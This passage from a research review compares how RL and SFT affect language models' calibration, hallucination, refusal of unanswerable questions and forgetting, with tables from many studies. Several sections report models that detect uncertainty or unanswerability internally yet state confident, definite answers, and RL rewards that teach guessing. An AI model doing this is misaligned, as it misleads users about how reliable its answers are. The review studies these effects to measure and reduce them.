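Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, followed the confidence of Qwen3-8B while GRPO trained it on mathematics. Average confidence, calculated from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Because ECE can fall just from better accuracy, they also report positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. These are their averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

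| Type of confidence | ECE before | ECE after | PCE before | PCE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.311 | 0.248 | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| Stated | 0.435 | 0.372 | 0.426 | 0.363 |

PCE rose for token probabilities but fell for stated confidence, so whether RLVR increases overconfidence depends on which type of confidence is measured. Several of the published PCE values are also larger than the ECE values, which should be impossible under the published formula because PCE adds up only some of the terms in ECE. Perhaps the researchers averaged over only the answers in overconfident bins. In that case, PCE could rise even while the number of overconfident answers fell.

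Ma and colleagues offer two theoretical arguments. The first is that, without a term that rewards variety, the best solution to RLVR puts all its probability on a single right answer. But any other mixture of right answers is equally optimal. The second, which is a better reason to expect token probabilities to rise, is that small gradient steps tend to favor whichever right answer is already most common.

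Their other argument is that improving accuracy conflicts with improving calibration. Let $R$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\phi$ be the model's confidence in that answer. If right answers tend to have higher confidence, a step that makes them more common also raises average confidence. An overconfident model needs lower average confidence, so the two goals pull in opposite directions. Using an inner product to measure how well the two gradients align, they derive

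$$\langle \nabla J_{\text{accuracy}}, \nabla J_{\text{calibration}} \rangle = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\, \text{Cov}(R, \phi),$$

where $\ell$ is the calibration loss and $c$ is average confidence. This is negative for an overconfident model if $R$ and $\phi$ rise together.

But the derivation treats accuracy as fixed when it calculates the calibration gradient, even though the same training step also raises accuracy. In this setting, accuracy rises in proportion to the variance of $R$, and average confidence rises in proportion to the covariance of $R$ and $\phi$. Suppose 40% of answers are right, with an average confidence of 0.95 for right answers and 0.85 for wrong ones. The variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and the covariance is 0.24 × 0.1 = 0.024, so accuracy rises ten times as fast as confidence and the gap between them shrinks. The covariance cannot exceed the variance, because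 confidence lies between 0 and 1.

The gradient argument therefore doesn't explain why RLVR would make a model more overconfident. It may explain why a calibration term in the reward can interfere with learning the task, which is what Ma and colleagues mainly use it for. It also assumes that each answer's confidence stays the same and only the mix of answers changes, but in the experiment the token probabilities themselves may have risen.

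### A bias in GRPO

RL can produce overconfidence even when the reward depends on confidence. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) studies yes-or-no outcomes that involve chance, such as the results of biological experiments. The model states a probability $\hat p$ that the outcome will be yes. Its reward is $\ln \hat p$ if the outcome is yes and $\ln(1-\hat p)$ if it is no, which should encourage it to state the true probability.

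GRPO undermines this by dividing each reward by the standard deviation of its group. Suppose the true probability is 0.7, and half the answers in a group state 0.7 while the other half state 0.9. All of them are scored against the same observed outcome:

| Outcome | Reward for stating 0.7 | Reward for stating 0.9 | Advantage of 0.9 before dividing | Advantage of 0.9 after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
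| Yes (70% of the time) | −0.36 | −0.11 | +0.13 | +1 |
| No (30% of the time) | −1.20 | −2.30 | −0.55 | −1 |

Without division by the standard deviation, stating 0.9 has an average advantage of about −0.08, so training discourages it. Stating 0.9 scores a little better than stating 0.7 when the outcome is yes, but much worse when it is no. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two differences equally large, so the average advantage of stating 0.9 becomes 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and training encourages the overconfident answer.

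Bereket and Leskovec tested this on simulated questions and by having Qwen3-4B predict whether altering a gene would strongly affect a cell. They used GRPO, PPO and RLOO, which compares each reward with the average of the others in its group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Algorithm | ECE, simulated questions | ECE, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
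| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

In the simulation, GRPO ended up predicting 1% whenever the true probability was below one half and 99% whenever it was above. Removing the division by the standard deviation of rewards fixed this, so the overconfidence comes from one design choice and not from RL in general. All four methods were about equally accurate at predicting yes or no, so checking only accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

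Training on old samples made little difference to calibration in the simulation. GRPO's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.239 with either one or ten updates per batch, and the other methods' ECE stayed at or below 0.008.

This result doesn't explain the overconfidence that Damani and colleagues found after RLVR, because their right-or-wrong reward doesn't depend on stated confidence. It also doesn't mean that GRPO always produces overconfidence when confidence is part of the reward. Damani and colleagues used a modified GRPO for RLCR and reached an ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA. In their setup, some answers to a question could be right and others wrong, whereas Bereket and Leskovec scored every answer in a group against the same chance outcome.

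### Comparisons with SFT

A theoretical argument suggests that SFT should produce better calibration than RL. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) consider a model that is 70% confident on questions it answers correctly only 60% of the time. The model could lower its SFT loss by moving some probability away from the answers it rates most likely. If that adjustment is easy to learn, the model should already have learned it during training. The same reasoning applies to pretraining, which uses the same kind of loss, but not to RL with a right-or-wrong reward, because the adjustment would not increase that reward.

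They tested three related versions of Mistral-7B by sampling 50 answers to each question and grouping those with the same meaning. The base model and the SFT version were better calibrated than a version trained with SFT and then the preference method DPO. But DPO is off-policy, so this isn't direct evidence about on-policy RL. The theory also doesn't cover models that reason at length, because they may be unable to predict their answers before they start reasoning. Even base models became poorly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned first.

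Yaldiz and colleagues come closest to a matched comparison of SFT and RL. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7B, 4B and 8B parameters on 500 examples of either common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) or content moderation (OpenAI Moderation). They tested each model on its training task and on a related dataset it hadn't seen, using the probability of the answer token as its confidence. The table averages their results over the three model sizes.

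| Test | Accuracy: base / SFT / GRPO | ECE: base / SFT / GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (trained) | 75.0 / 76.3 / 79.8 | 0.23 / 0.07 / 0.19 |
| OpenBookQA (unseen) | 86.3 / 86.9 / 91.1 | 0.12 / 0.05 / 0.08 |
| OpenAI Moderation (trained) | 79.4 / 86.5 / 88.5 | 0.19 / 0.04 / 0.11 |
| XSTest (unseen) | 79.8 / 83.0 / 84.6 | 0.19 / 0.09 / 0.15 |

SFT had a lower ECE than GRPO for every model and test. GRPO still improved on the base model's ECE in every case, so this isn't an exception of type (a). GRPO's improvement came mostly from higher accuracy. It remained about as overconfident as the base model, while SFT corrected the overconfidence.

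Yaldiz and colleagues trained their SFT models on answers without reasoning, so SFT directly trained the probability they later measured. The GRPO models reasoned before answering, and the probability of an answer after reasoning is nearly always close to 1. In the base models, the final answer had a probability above 0.99 in at least 94% of sampled responses. These results therefore provide little evidence about SFT on long worked solutions.

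In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that such SFT can accompany worse calibration, and that RL can partly repair it. They compared the stated confidence of three kinds of released models: Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models, DeepSeek's models trained by SFT on long reasoning, and models that other developers made from those SFT models by RL on programming or mathematics. SimpleQA and FreshQA test factual knowledge.

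| Test | Size | ECE: instruction-tuned | ECE: reasoning SFT | ECE: then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 14B | 0.625 | 0.719 | 0.705 |
| SimpleQA | 32B | 0.623 | 0.702 | 0.624 |
| FreshQA | 14B | 0.436 | 0.523 | 0.514 |
| FreshQA | 32B | 0.438 | 0.483 | 0.442 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 14B | 0.760 | 0.342 | 0.222 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 32B | 0.752 | 0.240 | 0.183 |

On factual questions, the 32B model recovered nearly all the calibration that appeared to have been lost, while the 14B model recovered very little. The 32B model must have recovered by stating lower confidence, because its accuracy on SimpleQA fell slightly, from 7.3% to 6.8%. On AIME, its expected calibration error fell even though its accuracy dropped from 65.7% to 51.3%.

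The evidence that SFT caused the original damage is weaker. DeepSeek trained its SFT models from base models, not from the instruction-tuned models in the table, so the first two columns aren't a before-and-after comparison. The instruction-tuned models also declined many more of the factual questions, and ECE counts only the questions a model attempts. But restricting the comparison to questions that both kinds of model attempted doesn't remove the difference. For the 32B models, ECE on those questions was 0.591 for the instruction-tuned model, 0.640 after reasoning SFT and 0.600 after RL. (*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) warns that RLVR can itself turn abstentions into confident answers.)

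The SFT and RL results are a real before-and-after comparison, and calibration changed in the opposite direction from what Damani and colleagues found outside the training task. Both findings could be right, because a right-or-wrong reward doesn't control stated confidence, and the direction it drifts in could easily depend on the starting model and the training recipe.

### Training models to state honest confidence

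Several studies from 2026 try to improve on RLCR. Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, rewards the reasoning and answer only for correctness, and the stated confidence only for being close to a target. The target combines whether this answer was right with how often all the answers in its group were right. With Qwen3-8B, DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128 on the five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. Without on-policy training, DCPO's accuracy fell to 56.3% and its ECE rose to 0.223, so on-policy data seems to help calibration too.

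They conclude that RLCR sacrifices accuracy, since GRPO scored 60.4%. But GRPO scored only 57.4% when the model also had to state its confidence, so on average, most of RLCR's apparent loss of accuracy may come from asking the model for its confidence. Damani and colleagues found almost no loss on their training tasks.

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards agreement among a model's sampled answers in a way meant to make agreement indicate correctness. It does not ask the model to state its confidence as a number.

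Wang and colleagues found that, before RL, the three models they tested stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. A better reward alone may not solve this problem because the gradient for a confidence value, as for any other answer, depends on how often the model states it. If a value would earn 0.2 more than the average reward, its gradient is 0.02 when it appears in one response out of 10, but only 0.0002 when it appears in one out of 1,000. After RLCR, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

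Their solution, CalibSFT, is a stage of SFT before RL. The starting model answers each question 50 times, and the researchers replace the confidence stated in each response with

$$c^* = 0.5 \times (\text{share of the 50 answers that are right}) + 0.5 \times z.$$

If the model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, its right answers get a confidence target of 80% and its wrong answers get 30%. Averaged over all its answers, the target is 60%, so the targets stay calibrated while distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Wang and colleagues then select the same number of responses for each target value, so the model trains on low confidence as well as high. It learns the confidence from all these responses, but the reasoning and answer only from the right ones.

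| Training of Qwen3-8B | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: ECE | Other tasks: accuracy | Other tasks: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 45.4% | 0.469 |
| RLVR | 64.2% | 0.315 | 43.9% | 0.515 |
| CalibSFT | 58.5% | 0.142 | 46.4% | 0.255 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 44.0% | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 45.7% | 0.182 |

CalibSFT alone greatly improved calibration without reducing accuracy on other tasks. Outside mathematics, however, it was worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612. Adding RLCR raised AUROC to 0.713. Starting from CalibSFT also lowered average ECE for all four other confidence-based RL methods that Wang and colleagues tested.

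Damani and colleagues had also tried a short SFT stage before RLCR on mathematics, which had a worse effect on prior abilities than CalibSFT. On other datasets, ECE improved from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, which they suspect was catastrophic forgetting caused by SFT. The training data may explain part of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the uncertainty discussions in their 500 SFT examples, while CalibSFT uses the starting model's own responses and changes only the stated confidence.

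## Hallucination and the loss of refusals on unanswerable questions

A model with low confidence in an answer can decline to give one. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) calls this abstention, and counts any response that avoids answering directly, such as "I don't know" or an explanation of what makes the question unanswerable. In one of its examples, a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A model that replies with a specific dose is hallucinating, which *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as generating content that lacks support in whatever the task treats as evidence.

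Getting a politician's birth year wrong is also a hallucination, but a model that knew more would have got it right. More knowledge wouldn't help a model work out the dog's weight. Tests with unanswerable questions therefore measure only whether a model abstains, while on factual questions a model can hallucinate less either by knowing more or by answering less often. RL could affect a model's knowledge and its tendency to abstain differently.

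### Why RL can reward guessing

Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both get 0. A guess with a 5% chance of being right then gets 0.05 on average, so training reinforces guessing. If GRPO samples five guesses and five abstentions for the same question, and one guess is right, the average reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3. The right guess gets an advantage of +3, and the wrong guesses and abstentions each get about −0.33. The five guesses together average +0.33.

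With other rewards, guessing pays only if the chance of being right, $p$, is high enough:

$$p > \frac{r_{\text{abstain}} - r_{\text{wrong}}}{r_{\text{right}} - r_{\text{wrong}}}.$$

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested two such rewards by training Llama 2 7B with PPO. Both gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. The first also gave −3 for abstaining, which is the usual right-or-wrong reward on a different scale, so guessing always earns more on average than abstaining. The second gave 0 for abstaining, so answering earns more on average only when the model has more than a 60% chance of being right. A blind guess on a four-option MMLU question earns −1.75 on average, which is better than abstaining under the first reward but worse under the second. As the test questions became less familiar, the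 first model increasingly guessed at random and the second increasingly abstained. The same happened on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions.

So RL doesn't necessarily teach models to guess. But most RLVR uses the first kind of reward, on problems that all have answers. If models then abstain less on unanswerable questions, they must be generalizing from training in which abstaining was never rewarded.

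### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured this loss. They needed problems that look like ordinary competition mathematics but have no answer, so they had OpenAI's o3-mini alter problems from DeepScaleR, the dataset that Fu and colleagues also used. It could make one of five changes:

- delete information that the solution needs
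- make that information vague, for example by replacing "the set {1, 2, 3, …, 2015}" with "the set of some positive integers"
- add an unrealistic condition
- ask about something the problem doesn't mention
- remove the question itself

o3-mini could also leave a problem unchanged if no change would be plausible. Two of the researchers checked a sample of its changes and judged 87% to be correct. Their agreement was only moderate, because showing that a competition problem has no answer takes substantial mathematical work. The test set was 246 human-verified problems. The dataset is called SUM, for Synthetic Unanswerable Math.

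Shi and colleagues then used PPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the original problems. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Besides the SUM problems, they tested the models on UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems, and SelfAware, a set of unanswerable factual questions such as where all aliens live.

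RL removed most of the models' refusals. Refusal rates fell for every model on every test, in some cases by more than 80% of the original rate. On UMWP, for example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the questions before RL and 8% after, a relative drop of 73%. The original rates were already low. Averaged over the three tests, no model refused much more than 20% of the unanswerable questions before RL.

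The scoring is also strict, because a response counts as a refusal only if the boxed final answer is "I don't know". A model that explains what is missing and then boxes something else gets no credit. RL may therefore have changed what the models write in the box more than their ability to recognize a missing condition. There was no SFT run for comparison, so this is an exception of type (c).

### Adding unanswerable problems to RL

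The remedy was to replace 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and give a reward of 1 for refusing to answer them. Each cell below shows the percentage after ordinary RL, then the percentage after RL with the unanswerable problems. The last column shows the average of the published accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Refusals: UMWP | Refusals: SelfAware | Refusals: SUM | Accuracy: mathematics |
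|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 / 81 | 1 / 94 | 1 / 73 | 52.8 / 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 / 85 | 9 / 99 | 2 / 90 | 53.4 / 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 / 4 | 16 / 35 | 0 / 1 | 49.4 / 47.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 / 79 | 1 / 70 | 0 / 75 | 33.8 / 31.8 |

The three larger models ended with far higher refusal rates than before RL, but their accuracy fell by 2.0 to 3.6 points. The largest drops were on AMC 23, at 3 to 10 points, though that test has only 40 problems, so 10 points is four problems.

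Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B learned almost nothing when unanswerable problems made up 10% of the training data, but its average refusal rate reached about 90% when they made up 30%. RL can't reinforce refusals that the model almost never produces, just as it can't reinforce confidence values that the model rarely states. A larger share of unanswerable problems gives the model more chances to produce a refusal.

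Shi and colleagues interpret the SelfAware results as evidence that training on mathematics taught the models to recognize the limits of their knowledge in general. That may be true, but a model that refused every factual question would score 100% on this test. All five benchmarks with answerable questions were in mathematics, so the results don't show how often the models refused factual questions they could have answered.

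A simple calculation suggests why refusals might spread too far. Suppose a fraction $u$ of the training problems is unanswerable and the model can't tell which ones. Refusing earns $u$ on average, while attempting an answer earns $(1-u)p$, where $p$ is the chance of solving the problem if it has an answer. Refusing is better whenever

$$p < \frac{u}{1-u}.$$

With 10% unanswerable problems, this makes refusing worthwhile on any problem the model would solve less than 11% of the time. With 30%, the threshold is 43%, and with 50%, refusing is always worthwhile. Real models can partly tell which problems are unanswerable, so the true thresholds should be lower. Still, the loss in accuracy grew with the share of unanswerable problems. At 50%, average mathematics accuracy fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama.

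### Abstention after reasoning training

*AbstentionBench* covers many more kinds of unanswerable question. Its 20 datasets contain over 35,000 such questions, including ones with false premises, missing context or no known answer. Three of the datasets come from standard mathematics and science benchmarks, with everything before the final question removed. A Llama model judges whether each response abstains, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains.

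In the best-known result, reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. This result comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1-32B, which both learned to reason by SFT alone, so it shows that SFT can damage abstention but does not directly test the effect of RL.

The evidence about RL comes from Tülu 3, an open family of models with a checkpoint released after each stage of training. Its developers trained a Llama 3.1 base model with SFT, then DPO, then RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), using PPO on mathematics and instruction following. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention mostly improved during SFT and DPO, then declined after RLVR, with a similar pattern in the 8B and 70B models. The main exception was questions with missing context, like the one about the dog, where abstention fell sharply during SFT.

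The two stages aren't a fair comparison of RL and SFT because they started from different models. SFT taught a base model to hold a conversation, probably with some examples of declining to answer. RL started from a model that had already learned to abstain, so there was more of that behavior to lose. If the order or the data had been different, SFT might have caused the loss instead.

Some of the lost abstention seems recoverable without more training. The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty while reasoning but then gave a definite answer. A system prompt describing when to abstain increased abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models, with little loss of precision. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally detect when a problem has no solution but don't report this in their answers.

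When Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on answerable questions improved, but its abstention stayed flat on one mathematics test and got worse on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 at different levels of reasoning effort were mixed.

### Hallucination rates in system cards

Much of the concern that reasoning models hallucinate more goes back to April 2025, when OpenAI (2025) published a safety report, called a system card, with o3 and o4-mini. In it, OpenAI compared the two models with the earlier o1 on PersonQA, which tests public facts about people, and SimpleQA, which covers many subjects.

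| Test | Result | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | Accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA | Hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| SimpleQA | Accuracy | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA | Hallucination rate | 44% | 51% | 79% |

On PersonQA, o3 hallucinated twice as often as o1 but was also right more often. If both rates are shares of all the questions, as their sums suggest, o1 answered 63% of the questions and o3 answered 92%. Right answers account for 12 of the 29 extra percentage points, and wrong answers for 17. This looks more like a loss of abstention than a loss of knowledge, which fits OpenAI's explanation that o3 makes more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate.

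None of this shows that RL caused the increase. OpenAI trained all three models with large-scale RL, so the table has no model trained without it. The models may also differ in starting model, data and amount of RL. Yu and colleagues explain that comparing complete systems shows the combined effect of everything that changed between them. OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less, and called for more research into the difference between o1 and o3.

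Hallucination rates haven't risen steadily in later models trained with RL. OpenAI's GPT-5 chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.7% for o3, which OpenAI describes as its predecessor. The rate for GPT-4o, an older model without long reasoning, was 12.9%. All four models in the chart could search the web, so the chart provides little evidence of how much they remembered.

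OpenAI's system cards from 2026 measure hallucination on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. In July, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported slightly fewer factual errors for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5. In September, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported substantially fewer for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. The hallucination sections of these two cards don't include PersonQA, so their results can't extend the 2025 comparison. The choice of conversations may also favor newer models. The conversations were selected for an older model's errors, so a new model that is equally error-prone overall could do better on them by making its mistakes elsewhere.

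Results for Anthropic's recent models are mixed. Anthropic reports that, on factual questions without web access, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right and more wrong answers. This resembles the change from o1 to o3, though here the net score fell slightly. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates much less than Sonnet 4.6. With Claude Opus 5, it found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of RL either.

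### SFT on facts the model doesn't know

SFT can also teach a model to guess. Suppose a training example gives the birthplace of someone the model has never encountered. The model can't work out the answer, but it can still lower its loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. Kang and colleagues call this a blind guess, and argue that models guess this way whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

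They tested this with the same Llama 2 7B model they used for RL. In one experiment, the right answers to the unfamiliar MMLU questions in the training data were always B or C, while the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over all four letters. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's predictions moved toward an even split between B and C, whatever the right answer was.

For TriviaQA, Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a question was by sampling 12 answers from the model before fine-tuning and counting the wrong ones. They then compared three ways of labeling the training examples:

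| Labels for SFT | Behavior on unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|
| The true answer to every question | Mostly wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, the true answer for the rest | Mostly "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" labels, regardless of familiarity | A mixture that doesn't depend on familiarity |

A training set can contain only true statements and still teach a model to make false ones. Adding refusals to the data prevents this only if they are attached to questions the model can't answer. These experiments show that the choice of labels can cause or prevent much of the hallucination, but they compare SFT runs with one another, so they don't show how much hallucination rose from its level before fine-tuning.

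This may put SFT on off-policy data at a disadvantage. A stronger teacher's solutions are likely to contain facts that the student hasn't learned, and SFT trains the student to state them as confidently as the teacher does. RL can reward only answers that the model produces itself, but a lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer based on facts the model has learned.

### SFT and RL from the same starting model

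*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to directly comparing RL and SFT on factual questions. It tests both released reasoning models and the models their developers started from. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for models that learned to reason by RL alone or SFT alone.

| Starting model | Training | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
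|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | RL | −3.8 | −5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | SFT | −2.3 | −1.1 |
| MiMo-7B-Base | RL | −3.1 | −29.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL | +0.6 | −20.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | SFT | +0.1 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | −3.3 | −16.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | SFT | −5.0 | +1.1 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT | −2.6 | +1.7 |

The first two rows share a starting model, and RL lost more than SFT on both tests. SimpleQA has over 4,000 questions and TriviaQA almost 18,000, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. This is some of the better evidence for an exception of type (a), in which RL forgets at least as much as SFT. But different companies trained the two models on different data, and the comparison doesn't control for how much each model's reasoning improved. The RL model might have lost more because of its training problems, or because it trained for longer.

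The scores also measure accuracy, not hallucination, so a model that had learned to say "I don't know" would lose points just like one that had started inventing answers. Yao and colleagues found that models trained only with RL often got stuck repeating the same flawed reasoning, or gave a final answer that didn't match their reasoning. These failures could explain part of the very large drops on TriviaQA, even if the models hadn't forgotten any facts.

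It is unclear whether the models still represent their own uncertainty. Yao and colleagues trained a classifier to read uncertainty from the models' internal activations, and it worked less well on models trained with only SFT or only RL. This suggests that those models lost some of this information, whereas *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* suggests that models keep it but don't express it. Both could be right, since knowing that a problem is unsolvable is different from knowing whether a remembered fact is correct.

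Yao and colleagues also argue, from how much training changed the weights, that forgetting can't fully explain the hallucinations. But Shenfeld and colleagues found that the size of weight changes predicts forgetting poorly, so this evidence doesn't rule out forgetting as the full explanation.

For models trained with SFT and then RL, the evidence conflicts. Yao and colleagues found higher accuracy in all four such models, by 0.6 to 4.7 points, but they compared only one, GLM-4-Z1-32B, with a base model. They compared DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4-Z1-9B with instruction-tuned relatives because the base models weren't available to them. They compared Qwen3-32B with itself with reasoning turned off, which shows the effect of reasoning before answering, not of training. In *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025), Li and Ng found that RL with a reward only for the final answer led models to make more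 false statements while reasoning. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds that in Li and Ng's results, RL often increased hallucination even after SFT. The two findings may be compatible, because a model can make more false statements in its reasoning and still give more right answers.

Yu and colleagues searched 58 sources for stronger evidence of a trade-off, namely a comparison in which one specific change, with everything else held fixed, improved reasoning and made the model less factually reliable. None of the sources established this, though that doesn't rule the trade-off out. They consider it reasonably well supported that rewards favor answering, but say that the decisive experiment is still missing. It would involve training copies of one model with different rewards, keeping the data and amount of training the same, and repeating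 each run with several random seeds.

Ordinary RLVR can nearly eliminate refusals, but SFT on long reasoning also reduces abstention substantially. As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have compared the two at a matched gain by training the same model both ways on the same answerable problems and then counting its refusals on unanswerable ones. This would take fairly little compute with Shi and colleagues' dataset, since each of their RL runs on a 7B or 8B model took about 150 GPU hours. By Kang and colleagues' account, SFT could easily do as badly as RL, because worked solutions to answerable problems don't contain refusals either.

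## Losses that average scores hide

A benchmark score is an average over questions, so it stays the same if a model loses many right answers and gains as many new ones. If a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right both before and after training, it may have answered the same 700 correctly each time, or it may have lost 150 right answers and gained 150 others. One model trained with RL and another with SFT could therefore show the same gain on the trained task and the same drop on other benchmarks, even if one had lost far more right answers.

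In *Synthesis by Design* (2025), Qwen2 7B's accuracy on MATH fell 6.5 points, from 46.2% to 39.7%, after SFT on synthetic data. But 9.1% of the problems went from right to wrong, so about 2.6% must have gone from wrong to right, offsetting more than a quarter of the losses in the average score.

### Counting questions that go from right to wrong

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted these changes for nearly 30 pairs of models, comparing each model before and after a stage of training. Multiple-choice tests complicate the count, because a lucky guess before training can become an unlucky one afterwards. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the $m$ options. If its accuracy is $a$ before training and $a'$ after, they estimate the share of questions that go from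 right to wrong by chance as

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a}{m-1}\,(1-a').$$

The fraction is the share of questions the model originally got right by luck, and the second factor is the share it now gets wrong. They subtract this product from the observed share. With four options and a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%, the correction is 0.067 × 0.3, or 2 percentage points. (Their own worked example subtracts about 4, which doesn't match the formula.)

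The correction is probably too small. Under the correction's assumptions, a model that scores 80% knows 73.3% of the answers and guesses the other 26.7%. If it takes the test twice without changing, it will guess right and then wrong on 26.7% × ¼ × ¾ = 5% of the questions. The formula subtracts only 1.3 points, which leaves 3.7 points of apparent forgetting. It subtracts too little because it assumes that questions the model guessed correctly are no more likely than any others to be answered wrong the second time. Real models often repeat the same guess, which would make the error smaller.

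Harmon and colleagues call forgetting low if it is under 10% and moderate between 10% and 20%. On that scale, reasoning training from a base model caused low forgetting in most areas, moderate forgetting of general knowledge and high forgetting of cultural knowledge. This training also brought large gains in mathematics and logic. When training started from an instruction-tuned model, the results depended on the amount of data. Small datasets led to little forgetting and few gains outside mathematics. Results with large datasets varied widely. OpenCodeReasoner models, trained on a narrow range of data, forgot a lot, while OpenThinker models, trained on a broader mix, forgot less. Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the differences.

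The study grouped RL and SFT together because forgetting looked similar under both. This seems to contradict RL's retention advantage, but the models weren't matched for how much they gained from training. Among those trained from base models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had been trained with GRPO, forgot the most. It often ignored the prompt's instructions and sometimes wrote random text in several languages. Another RL model, Intellect-2, forgot almost nothing, but it also gained almost nothing, even in mathematics. Neither result shows whether RL is better or worse than SFT.

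### Problems solved and then lost within one RL run

A model can also gain and lose correct answers during a single training run. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, tracked this in Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a vision-language model, during GRPO training on reasoning problems. Validation accuracy stopped rising after about 100 steps, but the number of problems the model had once solved and now got wrong kept growing.

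Their explanation also applies to text models. A problem contributes nothing to a GRPO update when its sampled answers are all right or all wrong. Updates from other problems still change the weights and can make the model worse at a problem it had mastered.

During a run with their own training method, Qin and colleagues returned to problems on which every sampled answer had been right. In 269 of 1,275 reviews (21%), the new answers were a mix of right and wrong. Even an unchanged model would fail some reviews. A model that solves a problem 97% of the time has a 22% chance of getting at least one of eight answers wrong.

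The number of problems that a model once solved but now gets wrong can also rise without any forgetting, because each test gives the model another chance to solve a problem by luck. If the model always has a 50% chance of solving a problem, the chance that it has solved the problem before but fails it now is 25% at the second test and 44% at the fourth.

A controlled experiment avoids most of this difficulty. Starting from the same checkpoint, Qin and colleagues returned mastered problems to training either immediately or after 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. The longer the delay, the further the delayed problems fell behind those returned immediately. This shows that early review helps, though some of the gap may come from improvement on the problems reviewed immediately. Their method, ReMind, uses about 2% of training prompts for such reviews. It raised average accuracy on eight image-and-text benchmarks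 from 60.3% with ordinary GRPO to 64.1%.

Qin and colleagues didn't measure these losses under SFT, so this is an exception of type (c). SFT may well have the same problem. Harmon and colleagues cite *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), which found that under both SFT and GRPO, models often lose solutions they produced earlier in training.

### Many tries instead of one

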